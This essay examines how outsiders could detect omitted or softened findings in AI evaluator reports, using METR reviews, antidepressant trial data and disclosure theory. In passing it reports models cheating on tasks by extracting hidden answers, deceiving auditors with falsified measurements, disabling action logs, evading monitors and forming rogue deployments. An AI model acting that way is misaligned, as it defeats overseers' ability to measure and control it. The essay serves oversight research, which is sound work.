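# Mechanisms that make omissions from AI evaluator reports verifiable

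## What evaluators withhold and when an omission can be checked

Companies that build advanced AI models let outside organisations test some of them, and the testers publish reports on what they find. These reports matter because, before a model's release, the only other account of its dangers comes from the company that built it. But the company usually controls what the testers may see, and its contract with them often lets it read the report and remove material before publication. Readers normally cannot tell whether a result is missing or whether someone has toned down a conclusion.

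Drug trials, financial audit, freedom of information and software security have long dealt with this problem, and people in those fields have developed ways to make gaps in a document visible, such as listing what was removed or inspecting the files behind a report. Cryptography offers a few more. How well any of these methods would work for AI depends on where in the process information is omitted and who is in a position to notice.

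### Evaluators and their reports

The *developer* is the company that builds a model and gives the evaluator access to it. The *evaluator* is an outside organisation that tests the model, or reviews the developer's claims about risk, and writes a report.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. It is funded mainly by donations and takes no money from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models. Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) describes the group's focus as "deceptively aligned" systems, which appear to share their developers' aims while pursuing others. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works against engineered pandemics, tests what models know about dangerous biology. The UK AI Security Institute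 (UK AISI) is a government body that was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. In its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), it wrote that it was not a regulator and was not responsible for release decisions.

Evaluators mostly get access to models because developers grant it. METR lists fifteen model evaluation reports and marks twelve as partnerships with the developer. The other three, which it produced with no company involvement, all cover DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download.

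A typical report describes what access the evaluator had, what it measured and what it concludes about risk. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the main measurement was a "time horizon", the length of software task, in hours of work for a skilled person, at which the model succeeds half the time. The model cheated often, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated horizon was about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40) if METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) if it excluded those attempts. METR reported all three estimates and said that none was a robust measurement.

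If METR had published only the 11.3 figure, every sentence in its report could still have been true. Leaving out the other two figures would have been an *omission*, which is a finding that is absent from the published report. A *finding* is any result or observation the evaluator reached, whether or not anyone published it. If METR had published all three figures but written that cheating "slightly complicated" the estimate, that would have been *softening*, which is publishing a finding with a milder interpretation than the evidence, or an earlier draft, supported.

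Some omissions are visible to readers. In May 2024 the UK institute published test results for five models under the names red, purple, green, blue and yellow. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) noted that readers did not learn which companies made the models or whether the institute had tested the latest versions. But readers could see that the real names were missing. This is *marked withholding*, in which the evaluator states in the report that it has left something out. In *silent withholding*, the reader gets no sign of the omission.

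### From a test result to a published sentence

If nobody tests for a danger, there is no finding to omit, but the reader learns as little about it as if a finding had been withheld. Developers have some influence over what gets tested. In 2025 OpenAI asked outside reviewers to look at the experiments in which it had fine-tuned its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b for harm, to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. According to METR (2025), OpenAI's guidelines allowed only recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk, that would improve the experiments or add new tests, and that the company could carry out within 14 business days. An earlier version had also allowed suggestions about mitigations.

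Limited time also affects what evaluators test. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes a tiered system that starts with quick automated tests and moves to slower work, such as weeks of probing by domain experts, only where the quick tests find something worrying. A danger that the quick tests miss may therefore never get the slower testing. The institute called it an open scientific question how far results from one tier can stand in for results from the next.

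Evaluators also omit material when they write the report, because there is always more than fits. A report with no redactions can therefore still leave out a lot. For example, when METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that deals with AI automating research, it had no specific redactions to assess, but its review drew on unpublished evidence, including answers to more than two dozen questions from an earlier review. Before UK AISI receives a model, it writes and approves a draft report that includes the kind of headline claims it expects to make. It does this to save time and allow for quality checks. If it also published the draft, outsiders could see which planned claims never appeared in the final report.

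The developer often sees findings before the public does. When the American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024, they shared their findings with OpenAI before the release, according to NIST, the US standards agency. Sometimes the developer also publishes the findings. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies on safety, that it reports outside testers' findings "where possible and relevant" in its system cards, the documents it issues alongside new models. An evaluator that publishes its own work can add detail. Apollo Research's *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* offered a deeper analysis of the model's deceptive tendencies, with examples such as handing falsified measurements to auditors.

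When an evaluator publishes its own report, cuts usually happen during the developer's confidentiality review, and the gpt-oss work contains a documented example. METR had made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. It judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six and only partly addressed the last, which asked for clear criteria for deciding that a model had reached a "High" level of dangerous capability. OpenAI replied that it had internal thresholds for biological and chemical risk, but did not share them. METR's discussion of this point had mentioned differences between OpenAI's published paper and an earlier draft. OpenAI asked METR to remove the mention because it treats drafts as confidential. METR complied, said so in a footnote, and added that its conclusions had not changed. A reader therefore knows roughly what was removed, where it had appeared and who asked for its removal,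 but can't tell whether the differences between the two versions were significant.

Very few people can notice changes made in the final edit. Under the confidentiality rules that METR (2026) described in February, only the researchers on a given evaluation can see the model's outputs, everyone refers to the model by a codename such as "playful-panda", and staff are told not to comment on AI companies based on non-public information. These rules are sensible precautions against leaks, but they also mean that a METR employee on another project would probably not know that a paragraph had been cut.

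### The Frontier Risk Report of May 2026

The fullest public account of these pressures is METR's description of its own work. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and much non-public information about how the companies used and monitored the models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists some of the evidence: six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges, and incidents that companies had reported privately. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but did not have the means to make one that would survive a determined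 effort to shut it down.

METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company then approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve the text of the public report. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, but said it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability, and explained why.

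Any company could leave without METR telling anyone, as long as it left before approving non-public information for the report. This seems to me the most serious of the limits, because it can hide all of a company's results. If the developer with the worst results leaves, the industry looks safer, and readers who see four companies listed can't tell whether a fifth had started.

Companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR flagged a redaction only if it judged the information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it called this judgement subjective. The report includes a general statement that, apart from the redactions it flags, there was "no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". METR disclosed that a number of "interesting pieces of color" supporting its key claims were redacted without being flagged.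 The companies received a courtesy draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments, to improve accuracy or add information.

The last limit is METR's dependence on good working relations with developers. METR said this had affected the design of the pilot, including the silent exit, and smaller decisions such as how hard to push back on redactions. It left out some unflattering claims, which it described as "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

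Any careful author drops claims that won't stand up, and METR's stated test required a claim to be weak on both counts before it was dropped, so METR was not admitting that it had buried solid findings. But METR itself listed these decisions under its relations with the companies, and "particularly relevant" is vague enough that concern for a relationship could affect how it is applied. Outsiders can't check whether that happened because they can't see the dropped claims. METR wrote, "We stand by our claims and conclusions even in light of these considerations." That may well be right, but outsiders have to take it on trust.

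The added independence did not carry over to METR's next model test. For the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. The two sides had an informal understanding that the review was for confidential material only, and METR said it made no changes to conclusions or tone as a result. It also pointed out that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the exercise as robust oversight. (METR obtained contract terms on disclosing what it withholds later in the year.)

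### Good and bad reasons for a gap

Much of what evaluators withhold should stay confidential. UK AISI works with details of how to elicit harmful abilities from a model and remove its safeguards, which would be as useful to an attacker as to a government. A METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic testing the systems that monitor its agents, and disabled or fooled some of them with modest effort. An exact account of how would help others do the same. Developers also have trade secrets, and METR thinks it "very reasonable" for them to check reports for these. Some technical details could speed up rivals, which is a safety concern as well as a commercial one if the rivals are less careful. UK AISI also keeps its test methods confidential so that nobody can game them.

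Acknowledging a gap can itself reveal information. METR warns its staff against confirming that they *don't* have access to something, since that reveals information by exclusion. An information hazard, a risk of harm from spreading true information, can therefore sometimes be a reason for not marking an omission, as well as for withholding the information.

The bad reasons for withholding something are the developer's embarrassment and the evaluator's fear that an unwelcome report will be its last. In a report, they look the same as the good reasons, and both kinds can be present at once. OpenAI's rule about drafts is an ordinary commercial rule, but it also happened to remove a comparison at the one urgent point where METR was still dissatisfied. I don't think anyone can tell from the footnote which consideration mattered, or whether there was only one.

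### Three conditions for checking

An outsider who wants to catch an omission, as opposed to suspecting one, needs three things:

1. **A record made before the cut.** Someone must have set the finding down before anybody removed or reworded it.
2. **An outside reader.** Someone who belongs to neither the evaluator nor the developer must be able to compare that record with the published text.
3. **Freedom to report the difference.** That person must be able to say publicly that the two don't match, even if they can't say what the missing material is.

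In a hypothetical case, an evaluator gives an unreleased model forty hacking exercises, and the model switches off the log of its actions in six of them. The published report gives the model's score but doesn't mention the logs.

A researcher might notice something while scrolling through transcripts, raise it on a call with the developer, and accept the explanation that the test machine was faulty, without anyone writing the observation down. If the evaluator then deleted the transcripts when the contract ended, an inspector who later gained access to every remaining file would find that they all match the report.

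Or perhaps the first draft included a paragraph about the six runs, and the evaluator and the developer's lawyers agreed to cut it. Both have copies of the draft, but no one else can compare it with the published report.

Suppose a third copy of the draft went to a university security researcher who commented on it. She sees that the paragraph is missing from the published report, but because she signed the developer's nondisclosure agreement, she can do little more than complain to the evaluator. Without the agreement, she could publish one sentence saying that the draft described conduct by the model that the report leaves out. She would not have to describe the conduct. Her sentence would prove that a cut was made, but not why, and readers would still need some way to judge whether it mattered.

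METR's pilot produced the right kind of record, since the private reports came before the public one, but it had no outside reader who was free to speak. Government evaluators may come closer to having such readers, since the UK government says that AISI's findings feed into its work with national security partners and international counterparts. But people who receive findings in confidence are badly placed to announce that the public version omits some. In the gpt-oss case, the public learned of the cut because METR chose to mention it in a footnote to a post that OpenAI had the right to review. If METR had left out the footnote, no outsider would have had the earlier text to compare with the published one.

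## Missing results and softened conclusions

Finding a missing result is mostly a matter of comparing two lists, the tests an evaluator ran and the tests in the published report. An outsider who has both lists can identify any test that appears only on the first, without understanding the tests or having a view on the results. A softened conclusion passes this check because the result is in the report. To show that someone softened it, the outsider needs an independent statement of what the evidence warranted, and people can disagree about that in good faith.

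To detect some omissions, outsiders also need an earlier plan to compare the report against. METR calculated all three of its time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol from one set of tasks, so if it had reported only one, a list of tests would have shown nothing missing. To notice the omission, an outsider would have needed to know the plan METR had for scoring cheating before it saw the results.

### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

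Medicine has the best measurements of both problems. Companies that want to sell a drug in the United States must report all their mid- and late-stage trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whether or not they publish them in journals. In a 2008 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues used the FDA's files as the complete record. For 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients in total, they noted whether the FDA had judged each trial positive and looked for the matching journal articles.

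The FDA judged 38 antidepressant trials positive, and 37 of those were published in journals. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published, 11 were published in articles that presented the outcome as positive, and only 3 were published as unfavourable. Ioannidis (2008) drew on these findings in *Effectiveness of antidepressants* to question whether the hundreds of favourable trials in the literature supported the drugs as well as they seemed to.

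A doctor who read only the journals would have seen 51 trials, 48 of them (94%) apparently successful. The FDA judged 51% of all 74 trials successful. If the companies had published every trial but left the 11 articles that presented their results too favorably unchanged, the journals would have shown 49 successes in 74 trials, or 66%. A perfect check for missing trials would therefore still have left the drugs looking better than they were.

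Missing trials can't explain any of the gap for two of the drugs. According to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, which reused the 2008 data, none of the trials of fluoxetine (Prozac) or controlled-release paroxetine had unpublished results. Yet the drugs' effects were 10% and 11% lower, respectively, in the FDA's data than in the journals.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for four newer drugs, which the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals published all 15 positive trials as positive. Of the 15 others, they reported 7 openly as unfavourable, presented 2 as successes, and did not publish 6. The share of unfavourable trials reported openly rose from 11% (4 of 37) in the older group to 47% in the newer one. The original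 paper had counted 3 of 36 for the older group. The journals' exaggeration of the average effect fell from 0.10 to 0.05 standard deviations, and disappeared when Turner and colleagues included only doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved. The numbers are small, though, and five of the six unpublished trials tested one drug, vilazodone.

The two trials that appeared as successes, both of desvenlafaxine, show how someone can soften a result without hiding anything. Each trial had failed on its main measure. The published article pooled the two and changed how patients who dropped out were handled. The original analysis carried each dropout's last score forward, while the article used a statistical model of how scores changed over time. The pooled result was statistically significant and appeared in the abstract and at the start of the results section. The unfavourable results of the separate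 trials were also reported, beginning on the fifth page of that section. When Turner and colleagues pooled the trials using the original method, the advantage over placebo was no longer significant (0.10 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.28), so the significant result depended on the change of method.

The newer method is respectable, and someone who read only the article would have had little reason to object to it. Turner and colleagues could object because the FDA had a record of which analysis was supposed to take priority. Companies submit a trial's plan to the FDA before the trial begins, so they can't later hide the trial or switch the outcome it was meant to measure.

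Researchers call this kind of favourable presentation "spin". Because identifying it by impression would have been subjective, Turner and colleagues used a nearly mechanical rule. They treated the first comparison of drug and placebo in an article's results section as its main result, and checked whether it agreed with the FDA's verdict. Separate teams extracted the data and reconciled their discrepancies. The rule misses subtler spin, so an article that led with the right number and then explained it away in the discussion would probably have passed.

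Turner and colleagues think policy changes played a major part in the improvement. From 2005, leading journals would publish a trial only if researchers had registered it before it started, and a 2007 US law required registration and the reporting of results. But lawsuits and bad publicity also encouraged fuller reporting, and enforcement of the law was lax, with more than $5 billion in accrued fines uncollected.

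Even with a register, AI evaluations would be harder to police in this way than drug trials. A drug trial is a single, large study that takes months and has one main outcome. An AI evaluator may run the same test dozens of times with different prompts, probe the model informally in between, and report on several dangers at once. Someone would have to decide which of these runs belonged in the register, and there may be no main result to look for at the top of the report.

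### Anthropic's factor of two

In the clearest AI case so far, an evaluator checked a report that a developer had written about itself. This differs from an evaluator toning down its own findings, but an outsider would need much the same materials to catch that.

The report, which Anthropic published in August 2026, covered several dangers, including AI that speeds up AI research, which could make models more capable faster than anyone can manage the risks. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company's public position was that its model Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's production systems, and that research was significantly faster as a result. Anthropic did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

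A factor of two also appears in Anthropic's own safety policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, set out the two conditions of the policy's threshold. Anthropic must observe or expect its models' overall capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI automating research, as opposed to, say, more computing power. (Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity and had not seen the unredacted evidence.)

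METR read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary on METR's work, describes how it differed from the public version. In public, Anthropic wrote that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

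In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold at the time.

The public sentence was true on Anthropic's own best estimate, and the company had some reason to think that the estimate was high. The public version kept the estimate but left out Anthropic's acknowledgement that it might already be over its threshold, which was plausible though not necessarily likely. That acknowledgement was probably the most useful sentence in the passage for a reader who wanted to know how close the company was to the threshold, so leaving it out looks like softening, though of a fairly mild kind.

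The evidence was also much too rough to show confidently whether the speedup had reached a factor of 2. METR published a broader assessment of Anthropic's research on the same day, and Brinsa gave its main figures. Scores on an index that combines many benchmarks had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under different assumptions about how hard the tasks were, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of the METR team settled on "about twice as fast", but said that 1.3 times or three times would not have surprised them. A fair public sentence would have conveyed this range, but "not yet by a factor of 2" did not.

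In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on November 10 it announced in an amended filing that it had. Anthropic said it based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Since the threshold covers both what the company observes and what it expects, the announcement doesn't prove that the August sentence was wrong. Anthropic could consistently hold that its July models had not doubled the pace and that later ones would.

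Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In remarks that Brinsa quotes from the Associated Press, he said AI was speeding up the company's research "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

Outsiders can't check METR's work the way METR checked Anthropic's. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR explained that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for them. If METR had written "somewhat faster" where the evidence supported "twice as fast", or the reverse, readers would have had no way to notice. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and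 could show other labs how to go faster.

### Fixing the benchmark in advance

If Anthropic's policy had not set a threshold, "not yet by a factor of 2" would have been an ordinary description, because readers would have had nothing to compare 1.97 with. Setting thresholds in advance would also work for an evaluator's own report. Suppose an evaluator writes down, before testing, that it will call a model's hacking ability "limited" if the model completes fewer than 10 of 40 exercises, "substantial" if it completes 10 to 25, and "severe" if it completes more. The model completes 14, but the published report calls its ability "limited". Anyone with the plan and the score can identify the softening, even if they know nothing about hacking. If the evaluator had chosen its adjectives after testing, such readers could only say that "limited" seemed a bit generous.

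Some scientific journals go further and decide whether to publish a study before its results exist. Under this model, called Registered Reports, reviewers judge the question and the method, so a disappointing result can't stop the study from being published. More than 300 journals had adopted it, at least as an option, by late 2021, though Turner and colleagues regretted that few major medical journals were among them. UK AISI similarly drafts its headline claims in advance, but keeps the drafts private.

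A threshold is only useful as a benchmark if it stays the same. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the company's previous report. The version that Cotra quotes took effect in July 2026, the same month as the models that METR's review covers. Anthropic may have had good reasons to reword it, since a company learns over time what it can measure. But an outsider who wants to know whether the evidence crossed the threshold now has to check two versions of it. The phrase "observe or expect" is also hard to check, because test results can show what a company observed, but only its internal documents can show what it expected.

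Wording written in advance also doesn't cover unexpected findings. If a model switches off the log of its actions during a hacking exercise, that may be the evaluator's most important finding of the month, but no plan would have included wording for it. Evaluators need a scale they can apply to any finding.

METR used such a scale in October 2025. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions by the model itself that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR sorted its objections into three grades:

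- A *minor* issue is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion.
- A *significant* issue introduces meaningful uncertainty about a claim, but METR does not believe that it affects the key conclusion.
- A *critical* issue is likely to affect the key conclusion.

METR also graded the reasoning and, where applicable, the information behind each of 16 Anthropic claims, and stated whether it agreed. It agreed with 14 and "mostly" agreed with the other two. With definitions like these, readers can see when an issue moves from "significant" to "minor" and know what the change means, whereas a change from "serious" to "notable" in ordinary prose has no fixed meaning.

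The scale measures every fault against the final conclusion, which is a weakness because a conclusion can be right even if the argument for it is poor. An example is METR's May review of an earlier Anthropic report on automated research (METR, 2026). METR found significant problems with the analysis, thought that a staff survey provided little evidence about the risk, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests. If METR had published only the sentence agreeing with Anthropic, that sentence would have been accurate but would have concealed most of the review.

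### From six significant issues to three

Comparing drafts is the most direct way to catch softening, because the earlier draft shows what the author once thought the evidence supported. In a rare disclosure about an earlier draft of the October 2025 review, METR said in a footnote that a previous version had contained 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version had 9 minor and 3 significant ones.

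Three significant issues remained. METR thought a model might pursue bad goals without spelling them out in its written reasoning, where Anthropic's monitors could see them. It also thought Anthropic had understated how far a model's awareness of being tested could distort tests of its behaviour. Finally, it pointed out that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of certain kinds of sabotage, such as poisoning the training data of future models.

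The number of significant issues could have fallen from six to three in several ways. Anthropic might have fixed three and left three. It might have fixed all six while METR found three more, since METR says that some of the issues in the final version were new. Or METR might have regraded some significant issues as minor. METR did not publish the earlier version, so outsiders cannot match the two lists item by item.

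Decent evidence suggests that much of the change was legitimate. Anthropic kept revising its own report between the draft METR received on August 20 and the last version METR saw on October 26, and METR says the final report addressed many of its earlier points. The best-documented correction was unfavorable to Anthropic. METR had asked whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning, which might teach a model to hide what it was thinking. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. A developer that only wanted a gentler review would have had little reason to make that correction.

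Anthropic had the right to review METR's text before publication, on the informal understanding that it would check for confidential information and would not be approving conclusions about risk. METR said that Anthropic made no modifications, and that METR itself changed no conclusions or tone as a result of this review. The assurance is valuable, but as worded it does not cover the preceding two months of questions, calls and messages in a shared channel, when most of the issues presumably disappeared. Nothing suggests that Anthropic pressured METR in those months, but a developer that wanted to talk an evaluator out of a finding would have a better opportunity in an early, friendly call than in the final legal review.

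One way to distinguish correction from pressure is to check what else changed when an evaluator dropped an objection. If Anthropic rewrote the passage METR had objected to, the objection succeeded. If METR dropped it after seeing new data or realising that it had misread something, METR can say so. A dropped objection is suspicious when the developer's text stays the same and nobody mentions new evidence. An evaluator could make this visible with a short list giving each issue's grade in the first draft, its grade in the final one, and the reason for any difference. Some reasons would have to be vague. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to its checklist of assumptions, for example, so it could sometimes write only "resolved by confidential evidence", and readers would have to trust it or rely on someone else who had seen the evidence.

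Honest correction should make some reviews harsher, so if every revision across many reviews favoured the developer, that would be grounds for suspicion. It wouldn't be proof, because reviewers often put every worry they can think of into a first draft, and a fair process would then remove more criticisms than it added.

METR has since made some of these comparisons possible. In March 2026, METR (2026) published separate reviews of two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, dated February 11 and March 3, with an appendix on how the reviews differed. It did the same in May for the report on automated research, and recommended that readers use its original review of the report as Anthropic first submitted it. Because each review refers to a fixed version of the report, readers can see whether a criticism disappeared after Anthropic changed the text. Any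 drafts METR wrote before the first published review are still private.

METR returned to a general assurance in October 2026, for a review it described as relatively lightweight. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the text. They said that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions. Their changes in response to Anthropic's feedback were minor, consisting of wording, clarifications and some improvements to methodology. Careful authors probably make such changes when they receive good comments, but the desvenlafaxine article also differed from the original analysis in methodology, and readers could assess that change only because someone else had kept the earlier numbers.

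## Report templates that require a statement on every risk domain

A report template lists risk domains, such as biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model and automated AI research. A body other than the developer sets the list, and every report must mark each domain as "tested, result stated", "tested, result withheld" or "not tested". Readers can compare a report against this list without needing an early draft, which evaluators rarely publish.

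Suppose an evaluator finds that a model is very good at breaking into company networks, and the developer doesn't want this reported. In a free-form report, the evaluator can write about biology and chemistry and leave out hacking. Most readers won't notice the omission, and those who do may guess that nobody had time to test it. The template has a row for cyberattacks, so the evaluator can publish the result, disclose that a result exists but withhold it, leave the row empty, or write "not tested". Readers can easily spot an empty row, and "not tested" would be a lie. The developer may still be able to keep the result secret, but no longer just by having the evaluator leave out the topic.

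### Why silence should count as bad news

A well-known economic theory implies that the template shouldn't be necessary, because readers would take an omission as a sign of bad news. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981. They considered sellers who know the quality of their goods and can prove it if they choose, but can't lie about it. Buyers who understand this assume that a silent seller has something to hide.

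Suppose an AI model's danger in some domain falls on one of five equally likely levels, with 5 the worst. Readers know that an evaluator has tested the domain, but the developer decides whether to publish the result and wants readers to believe the level is low. If no developer publishes, readers can only assume the average level, which is 3. A developer whose model is at level 1 or 2 therefore looks better if it publishes. Once those developers have published, readers will assume an average of 4 for the rest.

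| Levels still silent | Average that readers assume | Levels that gain by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 1 and 2 |
| 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 4, 5 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | none |

At the end only level 5 is silent, and readers know exactly what the silence means. Nobody had to compel anyone to publish.

The last step can easily fail, though, because a developer at level 4 only improves its standing from 4.5 to 4 by publishing. If publishing would do it more harm than half a level of standing is worth, for example by giving away a trade secret or helping an attacker, it will stay silent, and readers won't be able to tell level 4 from level 5.

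Ronald Dye, an accounting theorist, raised a bigger problem in 1985. Managers sometimes keep quiet because they have nothing to report, and they can't prove it. Such cases are common in AI evaluation, since evaluators run out of time or never get the access they need.

In an example with ten risk domains, five were not tested, and their average danger level is 3, assuming that the choice of what to test had nothing to do with how dangerous the model was. The other five were tested, and each sits at a different level from 1 to 5. If the developer publishes levels 1, 2 and 3 and withholds 4 and 5, the seven unreported domains total 5 × 3 + 4 + 5 = 24, an average of about 3.4. Sceptical readers who do this arithmetic correctly will assume a level of 3.4 for any unreported domain. The developer therefore benefits from publishing the 3 but has no reason to disclose the 4 or the 5, and readers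 will treat its two worst results as only slightly worse than average.

A compulsory "not tested" entry is meant to remove this cover. If everyone fills it in honestly, the five untested domains are labelled as untested, readers know that any empty row belongs to a domain with a result, and Grossman and Milgrom's argument applies again. But if nobody can catch a false entry, the developer will also want "not tested" entered for the domains at levels 4 and 5. The same seven domains that were left blank before would then be marked "not tested", and their average level would still be 3.4.

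Even a good chance of exposure won't deter false entries unless exposure carries an extra penalty. Suppose readers trust the entry and take "not tested" to mean level 3. After a false entry for a level 5 domain, they assume level 3 if nobody exposes the lie and level 5 if somebody does, which is what an honest entry would have told them. If the chance of being caught is 50%, the penalty must be as bad for the developer as a rating two levels higher. If the chance is 10%, it must be as bad as eighteen levels, though the scale has only five. A penalty of that size would have to come from outside the report, such as a fine or the evaluator losing all its future work.

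Several records could expose a false entry. A contract might name the domains that the evaluator agreed to test, or the developer's logs might show thousands of questions about network intrusion when the report marks that domain "not tested". Both records are private, so checking an entry requires some way to inspect them. The template also needs to define "tested". An evaluator that works in tiers, as UK AISI does, could stop after the quick automated tests and convince itself that "not tested" was accurate. It would be safer to count any run that produced output as a test.

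### Whether readers are sceptical enough

The theory also assumes that readers draw the right conclusion from silence. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this assumption in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). In each round, one participant saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and chose whether to show it to a second participant or stay silent. The first participant could not show a false number. The second then guessed the number and earned more for a closer guess, while the first earned more for a higher one. High numbers were therefore good news, and in theory the second participant should have guessed 1 whenever the first stayed silent.

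The participants who knew the secret number mostly showed it when it was high and hid it when it was low. How much they hid depended on what they expected the guessers to guess, and on average their expectations were accurate. Many guessers were not sceptical enough when a number was hidden and guessed too high, unless they got repeated feedback on their earlier guesses.

Readers of AI reports seldom get that kind of feedback, because withheld results usually stay withheld. They also have a harder task than the participants, who knew that the other person had a number. But some readers are regulators or specialists who know the companies well, and the experiment doesn't show how they would behave.

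The theory fails even if only some readers are trusting. In the earlier case, every domain has been tested and readers know it. If half of them assume that silence means the average level of 3, and the other half reason perfectly and assume 4.5, the average reading of silence is 3.75. Developers at levels 4 and 5 then both do better by saying nothing. An explicit row helps the trusting readers because they no longer have to notice that a topic is missing. But they may still worry too little about a "withheld" entry, which can be a hint that the result is bad.

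### STREAM and the details inside a row

The most detailed template for AI test results, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), covers only the chemical and biological part of the list. It sets out 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of abilities in those areas, developed after consulting 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. A report should give, among other things, the number of questions, the exact version of the model, the uncertainty in the score and the performance of human experts. A grader awards one point, half a point or nothing for each criterion.

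McCaslin and colleagues don't deduct marks when report writers omit sensitive details, "so long as they explicitly confirm in a model report that they shared" the details with an independent party, such as a government safety institute. That party must also provide a statement about what it received. This is stricter than accepting a bare "tested, result withheld", since a second organisation has to vouch for the missing part. Where possible, McCaslin and colleagues prefer redacting words to removing whole items. In their model example, a test question on modifying a pathogen, the pathogen and the laboratory steps are blacked out, but the approximate length of the missing text and the question's difficulty relative to the rest are given.

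STREAM is a weak check on omissions because it applies only to tests that appear in a report. If a developer ran a virology test, disliked the score and left the test out, the remaining tests could still earn full marks. McCaslin and colleagues also say that they grade only the reporting, so a report on a badly flawed test can comply if it gives readers enough information to see the flaws.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) used 28 criteria to grade the reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published in spring 2025 for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison counted only 23 because some criteria are alternatives to each other. Two analysts graded most of the tests independently, all three authors settled disagreements, and the companies could object before the grades became final.

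Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by at least one report, and 8 of those were fully met by at least one. No report met the other 7. The reporting on individual tests met fewer criteria. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risk. The figures for the best-reported tests of the other models were 11 of 23 for Claude Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

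These reports came out before STREAM existed, so the grades describe the companies' reporting habits, not their compliance with it. The grades probably also make the industry's reporting look better than it is, because Reed and colleagues picked companies that were already among the most open. Some others had published no report for their leading models, or too little for a useful comparison.

### The model report in the EU code

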